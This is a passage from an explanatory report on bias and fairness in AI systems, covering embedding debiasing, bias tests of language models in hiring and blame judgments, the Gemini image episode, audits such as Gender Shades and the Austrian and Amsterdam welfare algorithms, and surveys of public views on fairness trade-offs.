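Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender information was still there. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most male, then had a clustering algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors and 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words identified the original leaning of 4,000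 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the correction. A rival method, which confines gender to one coordinate during training so that users can drop it, removed even less of the gender information, leaving the classifier 96.5% accurate.

The reason is that gender contributes very little to the similarity between most words. For vectors of length 1, similarity is

$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{v} = (\vec{w} \cdot \vec{g})(\vec{v} \cdot \vec{g}) + \text{the contribution of all other directions}$$

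In Bolukbasi and colleagues' data, the projection of an occupation onto the gender direction averaged 0.08, ignoring its sign. For two occupations with projections of that size, the gender direction contributes 0.0064 to their similarity score, on a scale where identical words score 1. Removing the gender direction leaves "nurse" about as close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" as before, and software that screens résumés can still learn to prefer words that men use more often. Deleting the direction works about as badly as deleting the gender column from a bank's records, because in both cases the remaining data contain proxies for gender.

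Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the correction mostly hid the bias. This is a fair criticism of claims that the corrected vectors are neutral. But some of the remaining information is ordinary meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, and vectors without any such meaning would be useless. Whether the remaining information does harm depends on how a later system uses it, which their experiments did not test.

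### Methods for current models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models calculate a new vector for each word in each context, so engineers can't remove bias by correcting a single table of vectors. They can instead change the training text, the later stages of training, the instructions given to the model or its internal calculations.

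Data balancing changes the text that the model learns from. An engineer might add a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, so that "she is a surgeon" appears as often as "he is a surgeon". This is similar to reweighing. It is hard to evaluate on a leading model because a clean test would require training the model twice, once on each version of the text, and few researchers outside the large companies can afford that. Swapping the genders in every sentence also produces false sentences, for example about men giving birth, so someone has to decide which ones to leave alone.

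In preference training, which comes later, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give the preferred kind more often. If the raters mark down sexist answers, the model should produce fewer of them, but it can also pick up the raters' other leanings. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, looked for such effects in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They compared the base model with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that includes preference training, by giving each model descriptions of the same bad behaviour by a man and by a woman. Post-training often increased the extra punitive language directed at men, while the more sympathetic language for women remained. However, post-training also teaches a model to give structured advice, and the comparison cannot show whether the raters' preferences or this broader change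 caused the increase.

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested such instructions in hiring, using commercial models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models including Gemma-2 27B and Mistral-24B. The instructions failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between races or genders, even though earlier studies had suggested that simple instructions could eliminate bias.

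The same study then edited the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes a text. The method, affine concept editing, is a descendant of Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction. It finds a direction $\vec{v}$ that tracks gender or race and changes each activation vector $\vec{h}$ to

$$\vec{h}_{\text{new}} = \vec{h} - (\vec{h} \cdot \vec{v})\,\vec{v} + c\,\vec{v}$$

where $c$ is the same for every applicant. Instead of setting the gender component to zero, the edit sets it to a fixed neutral value, because zero may not be neutral inside a particular model. Gaps in interview rates fell to below 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models largely kept their performance on other tasks. The directions came from a simple artificial data set but also worked in the realistic settings.

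This is the best result for any of the four methods, although an employer can use the method only with a model whose internals it can access. The result does not contradict Gonen and Goldberg, because they asked whether gender could be recovered from the vectors, while this study measured decisions. A model may retain information about gender without using it to choose candidates. But the result depends on which signals of gender the test includes, and real résumés contain others besides the name.

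### Résumé experiments

Most résumé experiments borrow a method from research on human employers, in which researchers send out the same application under different names. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. According to Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*, all 22 models chose the CV with the woman's name more often. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, had already reported a bias against men in résumé scoring and called it "overdebiasing".

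Experiments that also vary race have less consistent results. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspected that post-training meant to correct bias was the cause. By contrast, the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports racial, gender and intersectional bias in how three models ranked résumés. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* adds that the discrimination particularly affected Black men. An audit that checked gender and race separately would understate this penalty, because the averages for men and for Black candidates both include people who do not face it.

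The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. The Washington researchers tested retrieval, in which a model turns the job description and each résumé into vectors and ranks the résumés by how close their vectors are to the job description's. A retrieval model doesn't produce the kind of answers that raters read and preference training shapes.

A model can also treat women worse when it writes the résumés itself. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, across 54 occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, then gave the women's résumés lower scores. Stanford University (2025) reports that older men received higher ratings even when ChatGPT started from the same information. These results are compatible with Rozado's, because a model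 may prefer the woman when two résumés are equally good and still give women less experience when it writes the résumés.

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening of résumés by AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random, and then had models score them. Women scored lower than men in some occupations dominated by men and higher in some dominated by women, so the average gap was close to zero.

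Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, gives the sizes of the gaps in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. Recommended pay differed by 1.6% on average, or $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. These gaps are small, but a screening threshold magnifies them. In occupations where women hold fewer than a tenth of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

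Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing each occupation separately, since a system that is unfair in particular jobs would pass an audit based on averages. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) provide some support from Mexico in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*. They changed only the name and reported gender on more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs and also found gaps that depended on the occupation. Such audits need large samples. Even 35,280 résumés come to only 60 for each combination of model and occupation, before they are divided by gender or race.

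In the PNAS study, asking the models to be neutral made almost no difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the original gap in the most segregated occupations. Giving the models more detail about a candidate's education and experience reduced some of the differences in the résumés they wrote, presumably because the models had less to invent.

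Another remedy is to hide gender from the model. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* concludes that masking demographic details can reduce unfair treatment. This should work well when two résumés differ only in the name. In the PNAS study, however, a classifier identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés after the researchers had removed direct references to it, because the models had written gender cues into the descriptions of people's work. Masking names during screening does not remove these cues, and correcting the screening model helps only if the correction also covers them.

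### Gaps that disadvantage men

Language models' tendency to favour women in hiring tests is part of a wider pattern. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave OpenAI's models sentences in the style of a schoolchild and asked them to imagine the writer. GPT-4o almost always attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to a girl, but attributed about a quarter of the stereotypically masculine ones to someone other than a boy. The older GPT-3.5 did the same with about half of the masculine sentences, and its answers sometimes gave diversity as the reason.

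This asymmetry does little harm by itself. Fulgu and Capraro then asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to mistreat someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each question 20 or 50 times.

| Act | Woman as victim | Man as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 |

The difference for torture was not statistically significant. GPT-4 rated torturing a woman as far more acceptable than harassing one, though torture is more harmful. In a longer story about disarming a bomb, its average rating was 6.40 when a woman had to use violence against a man and 1.75 when a man had to use it against a woman.

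Fulgu and Capraro argue that if GPT-4 were protective of women in general, the bias would also have appeared for torture. They attribute it instead to post-training that concentrated on harassment and abuse because these are central to public debates about gender. When they asked GPT-4 to rank the same acts by seriousness, it put torture above abuse and abuse above harassment, without distinguishing between male and female victims. This fits their explanation, since the model may have learned to reject certain phrases without weighing the harm. But they did not test a model before and after post-training, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

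*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found the same effect in six of ten models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. These six judged abusing a man more acceptable than abusing a woman. The ten models also differed sharply in their overall moral judgments, so a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

Si and colleagues' study of everyday conflicts is closer to how people use chatbots. Their test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour and asks for advice. In one, the user has spent money meant for feeding a shared bee colony. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, recorded how each answer framed the behaviour. The table shows how often five of the ten models put the full blame on the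 user.

| Model | Intimate conflicts: men | Intimate conflicts: women | Public conflicts: men | Public conflicts: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 61% | 71% | 66% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 77% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

Across all ten models, men received full blame 23 percentage points more often in intimate conflicts and 6 points more often in public ones. The choice of Gemini as judge seems to have mattered little, because GPT-5.4 agreed with it on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of comparisons. Three human annotators, who did not know the user's gender, also broadly agreed with Gemini.

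*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out a flaw in the figure for intimate scenarios. In each pair of these scenarios, the man had a female partner and the woman had a male one, so both people's genders changed at once. The models may have been harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. In the public conflicts, the other person's gender stayed neutral, so the 6-point gap is a better measure of how the models treat the user.

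*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) separated the two effects by varying both people's genders in 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Popular AI gives the results for four models. If the person asking was a woman, the odds of blaming her fell by 9% to 52%. If the other person was a woman, the odds of blaming the person asking rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2, enough to raise a 20% chance of blame to between 40% and 70%. Most verdicts did not change with gender, but those that did consistently favoured women. Protectiveness towards the other person therefore probably explains much of the larger gap in GAMA-Bench.

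Controlling or violent men are, on average, more physically dangerous to their partners than controlling or violent women are, which could justify some of this protectiveness. If danger explained the gaps in GAMA-Bench, they should be largest for violence. The gap in the models' severity ratings was largest there, but the gap in full blame was smallest, at 19 points, compared with 26 points for invasions of privacy. Danger could justify urging a woman to take more care, but it is a poor reason to excuse a woman for reading her boyfriend's messages while condemning a man for doing the same to his girlfriend.

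### The Gemini images and difference awareness

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that a request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 could produce Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other requests produced historically inaccurate Vikings and popes. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Supporters of American rules on ideological neutrality in AI later cited the episode.

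An image generator trained on photographs from the web may draw a man whenever someone asks for a doctor. The request leaves the doctor's gender and race open, so it is reasonable to correct the generator to show a variety of people. Gemini applied the same correction to a request for a German soldier in 1943, which leaves much less open.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) attribute the pictures to treating every distinction between groups as unfair. Their other examples include Claude's claim that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They propose also measuring difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should.

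Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might be allowed to refuse at a job interview. A baseball cap is the right answer and a hijab is not, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. They calculate two scores:

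$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{questions that call for a distinction}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions} + \text{distinctions where none was due}}$$

The second score, contextual awareness, is needed because a model could do well on the first, difference awareness, by always distinguishing between groups. Suppose a model distinguishes correctly in 600 of the 1,000 cases that call for it, and also in 200 cases that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 75%, because 600 of its 800 distinctions were correct. If it then makes only 300 correct distinctions and 50 unwarranted ones, contextual awareness rises to 86% while difference awareness falls to 30%.

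Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular older fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. In three of the larger models, four standard debiasing instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some of the decline came from factual errors. After being instructed to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences instead led them to make unwarranted distinctions.

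These scores may understate the models' abilities. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. It splits the task into two steps, asking the model first to identify the relevant differences and then to make a decision. This significantly improved the results of ten models on four tests. The approach is more promising than a general instruction to be unbiased because it makes the model consider the particular case.

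Treating groups differently is easiest to defend when the question is about facts, such as who served in the German army or whom a country's law allows it to conscript. Wang and colleagues call such questions descriptive, and four of their eight sets contain them. The other four sets are normative, meaning that the right answer depends on values. One has questions about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither into a given occupation, and the answers scored as correct favour marginalised groups that are underrepresented in it. Someone who believes in equal treatment would answer "neither" every time and be scored as lacking awareness. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind these sets, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

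## Audits of systems in use

An audit examines a system that a company sells or a public body uses, and how people work with it. After one audit, three makers of face-analysis software cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least half. In Amsterdam, reweighing the training data nearly closed a gap between groups in a welfare-fraud model before launch, but new gaps appeared once the model screened real applicants. Auditors often cannot find out whether a system was wrong about the people it turned away, and several fairness criteria cannot be measured without that information.

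### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether the person in a photograph is a woman or a man. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two standard collections of test photographs, in which 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection, which the US government had released, so a product could misclassify all of them and still classify 95% of the people correctly.

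Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, which runs from I to VI. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because skin colour varies widely within a race and countries define races differently.

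| Share misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its numbers only fit together if the rate is the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

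The error rate for darker-skinned women is higher than the separate effects of gender and skin color added together would predict. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so adding the two effects predicts an error rate of about 6% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5%. The same calculation predicts about 8% for Microsoft and 19% for IBM.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody in the other groups. The sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the pattern was similar for the other two products. Skin colour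 itself may still not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on updated versions, which all three companies had released within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found that they misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

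The three companies' improvement shows that the gap could be fixed. It also suggests that public criticism pushed them to act, although the comparison doesn't show how much Amazon and Kairos had improved over the same period. It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond this test, because the companies knew which photographs the auditors had used. The photographs were also posed portraits in good light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary pictures.

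Face recognition software identifies people rather than guessing their gender. A false match, in which the software takes two people for the same person, can make an innocent person a police suspect. Gendered Innovations cites a 2019 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's testing body, in which Black women had the highest false match rate of any group. The products tested are now at least seven years old, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

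### Austria's employment algorithm

In October 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a program that would estimate every job seeker's chance of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how it sorted people into three groups. Group A had a chance above 66% of getting at least 90 days' work within seven months. Group C had a chance below 25% of getting at least 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else went into group B, which was to receive most of the money for training and other support. The AMS argued that expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of the other two groups.

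Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had not published the underlying data, so Allhutter and colleagues worked from the developer's technical papers, official reports and the AMS's answers to public inquiries. The only model published in detail, which predicted short-term job prospects, subtracted 0.14 from a woman's score. It also included a variable for care duties that applied only to women.

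The model was a logistic regression, in which subtracting 0.14 multiplies the odds of finding work by

$$e^{-0.14} \approx 0.87$$

If a man had a 67% chance, a woman with the same record would have about a 64% chance. He would be in group A, but the deduction would put her in group B, where she would get more support. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction in the long-term model would move a woman from group B to group C and reduce her support.

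The AMS defended the deductions as a truthful description of the labour market's "harsh reality". If employers are less likely to hire women, a forecast that ignores gender will overstate women's chances. This is essentially an appeal to calibration. The head of the AMS justified the treatment of care duties in the same way, saying that in the data, care duties hardly affected men's prospects. The AMS also pointed out that caseworkers made the final decision, and that their assessments had tended to be more pessimistic than the program's.

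Allhutter and colleagues replied that even an accurate forecast can worsen a disadvantage. If discrimination by employers puts someone in group C, the AMS offers that person less support, and their chances of finding work fall further. The next version of the model is then trained on that outcome. A policy of equal spending on men and women might have limited the damage, but the government had recently dropped it.

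They also questioned how accurate the forecast was. The model applied the same deduction to all women, although employers in some sectors prefer to hire women. It reduced health to a yes or no. The law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used none, so discrimination by employers appeared only as a characteristic of the job seeker. Bath (2024), in *Design for Justice*, connects "data fundamentalism", the belief that data represent reality directly, with the hope that such a program would distribute public money more fairly.

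*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test the program's fairness on individual records, using data on young job seekers in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to wrongly place women in the high-chance group, which would have denied them support they needed. The harmful error for these women was therefore an overestimate of their chances, whereas the public debate had focused on the deduction from their scores. This result may not hold for older women or for mothers with care duties. Most of the debiasing methods the study tested reduced the differences between women and men with only a modest loss of performance.

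*Algorithmic Profiling*, a separate evaluation by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, tested the reason for sorting people at all. It found no systematic evidence that support programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for people with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the medium group therefore did not bring the savings the AMS expected. This is a more serious problem for the AMS than the dispute over the deduction, because even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have justified giving group C less.

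Austria's data protection authority banned the program in 2020 because it saw no legal basis for profiling job seekers. The authority did not rule on whether the deduction was fair. The AMS won its appeal in the Federal Administrative Court, and the authority then appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court. Achterhold and colleagues reported that case as pending.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed its welfare model amid a national scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should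 examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and in more than half of their investigations of applications they found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that uncovered a real problem.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes. Amsterdam gave journalists the code and agreed to run their tests on its data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results.

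The city's fairness criterion was the false positive share:

$$\text{false positive share} = \frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

The more common false positive rate divides by only the number of people whose applications were in order. The table shows how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
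| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

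This choice still allowed a considerable gap between the groups. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have met the city's criterion but flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by reweighing the training data. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among past cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal.

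Other gaps widened. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, presumably because flagging a non-Western applicant now took stronger evidence. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse. Lighthouse Reports calls such side effects mathematically guaranteed, but that is too strong, since several gaps can shrink together without contradicting the impossibility proofs.

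In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It was confident enough to run nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023, and the direction of the bias reversed.

| | Gender wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
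| Caseworkers, before the model | Women | Dutch |
| First model, trial run | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Reweighted model, trial run | Men | About equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. According to Lighthouse Reports, it probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the threshold for flagging could have solved the problem of excess flags.

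The reversal is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the people whose records the city had used to set the weights, and chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of about 3.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.6. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be about 6.6 points, clearly outside the margin. The pilot was therefore too small to measure the new bias precisely, but it gave the city no grounds for claiming that the model was fair.

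The project's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

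After ending the pilot, Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, who by the city's own measurements also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". A biased model can still be an improvement on biased caseworkers. But the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

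Some opponents would have rejected even an unbiased model. In 2022, a council representing welfare recipients called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighing by nationality would not protect migrant women in particular. The city's published results cover eight characteristics one at a time, so they can't show whether he was right.

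### When nobody sees the outcome

Audits of systems in use can cover what people do with a model's output, which testing the model alone would miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform that ranks candidates, then draw up shortlists for employers. Women and men did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at only 79% of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data.

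The Barcelona agency keeps no record of the candidates the platform's search leaves out, and it does not systematically find out whom employers hire. The data also contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell could therefore compare selection rates but not test equal opportunity, which requires knowing who was qualified.

An auditor cannot tell from a lender's records whether it approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate in each group, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and 40 people in each group repay. Its records for the two groups are identical, and an auditor can confirm both demographic parity and predictive parity. But if 10 of the refused women and 40 of the refused men would have repaid, the bank approved 80% of creditworthy women (40 of 50) and 50% of creditworthy men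 (40 of 80).

In Amsterdam, investigators checked the people whom the model flagged. For everyone else, the city counted the model as correct if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate. The false positive rate therefore depended partly on the judgment of caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. The city could measure its chosen criterion, the false positive share, more reliably because it depended only on the results of the investigations and the number of applicants.

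One remedy is to check a random sample of the people the system would normally leave alone or refuse. A bank could approve a few randomly chosen applicants below its threshold and accept that some will default. A welfare office would have to investigate people it has no reason to suspect, which is the harm Amsterdam was trying to reduce. The Austrian case is different because official records can show who found work but not what would have happened with different support. If someone in group C gets little help and stays unemployed, the forecast counts as correct even if training would have led to a job. Gender Shades avoided these problems because the auditors had a label for every face.

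Auditors also depend on what the owner of a system lets them see. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city's own totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. In Barcelona, neither the agency nor the auditor learned how the platform ranks candidates. Published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which only 5% of the employers covered by the law had published one, and 96% of the published audits reported passing results.

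Researchers disagree about how much an authority can learn about discrimination before a system affects anyone. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes studied a Rotterdam welfare-fraud model that disproportionately affected migrant mothers. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, they argue that the city could have found the problem before launch by comparing the model's categories with the history of Dutch welfare policy. Such a review needs no outcome data, so it can identify a suspicious category early, but it cannot measure how many people the system will wrongly flag.

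## Surveys of what people think is fair, by party and gender

In surveys, most Americans will give up a few points of accuracy to treat groups more equally, but support falls quickly as the loss grows. Democrats choose the more equal algorithm about twice as often as Republicans, and in some studies women choose it more often than men. But members of both parties react about equally to lost accuracy, and liberals and conservatives approve about equally of algorithms that ignore group membership.

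### Paying for equal impact with accuracy

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,975 American adults to choose between two algorithms. The equal treatment algorithm left out protected attributes and was more accurate, but it misclassified members of one group more often. The equal impact algorithm aimed to remove that disparity and was less accurate. Each person made 12 choices, four each about lending, insurance and health care, for a total of 23,700.

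This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each choice and estimate how much each one matters. The features included the accuracy of both algorithms, the group that the equal treatment algorithm disadvantaged, the size of that disadvantage, and how serious the consequences were. People chose equal impact in 53.5% of cases. The accuracy loss and the size of the disadvantage had by far the largest effects. Naming people of colour rather than women as the disadvantaged group raised support for equal impact by only 4 points.

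Mourali and colleagues were unsure whether people had understood the percentages, so they ran a second study on loans with 594 adults, who first had to pass a comprehension test. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. The table shows the probability of choosing the equal impact algorithm.

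| Accuracy lost | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | – | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | – | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | – |

(The second study also tried a 20-point loss, but Mourali and colleagues dropped those answers because a typing error had shown one refusal rate as 917%.)

A larger disparity instead raised support for equal impact, from 47% to 61% when the disparity widened from 5 to 20 points in the first study, and from 29% to 73% when it widened from 4 to 20 points in the second.

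Support fell faster in the second study, perhaps because each participant answered five questions that differed only in the accuracy loss. The second study's figures also appear to be a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant. Participants differed so much that support across the whole sample was probably less extreme, at roughly 71% for a 2-point loss and 27% for a 15-point loss.

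The debiasing methods that Chen, Sarro and colleagues compared lowered accuracy by about 2% on average, so a bank that debiases its model would usually be near the top of the table, where the losses are small and most people accept them.

The source of the lost accuracy also matters. In the version with 5 and 25 wrong refusals, equal impact approves ten more qualified women for every ten more qualified men it refuses. If equal numbers of men and women are qualified, the total number of wrong refusals stays the same, so all of the lost accuracy must come from loans to people who will not repay. Participants also read that accuracy raises the bank's profits. Someone who rejected equal impact at a 15-point loss may have been concerned about bad loans rather than opposed to adjusting for gender.

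### The party and gender gaps

| Probability of choosing equal impact | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 66% |
| Independents | 54% | 41% |
| Republicans | 33% | 34% |
| Women | 62% | 60% |
| Men | 49% | 36% |

The 33-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the first study is larger than the effect of raising the accuracy loss from 5 to 20 points, but the loss shifted both parties by similar amounts. Democrats preferred equal treatment only when equal impact reduced accuracy by 20 points. Republicans preferred equal treatment at every loss except 5 points, where they split about evenly. Mourali and colleagues report this comparison only for the first study.

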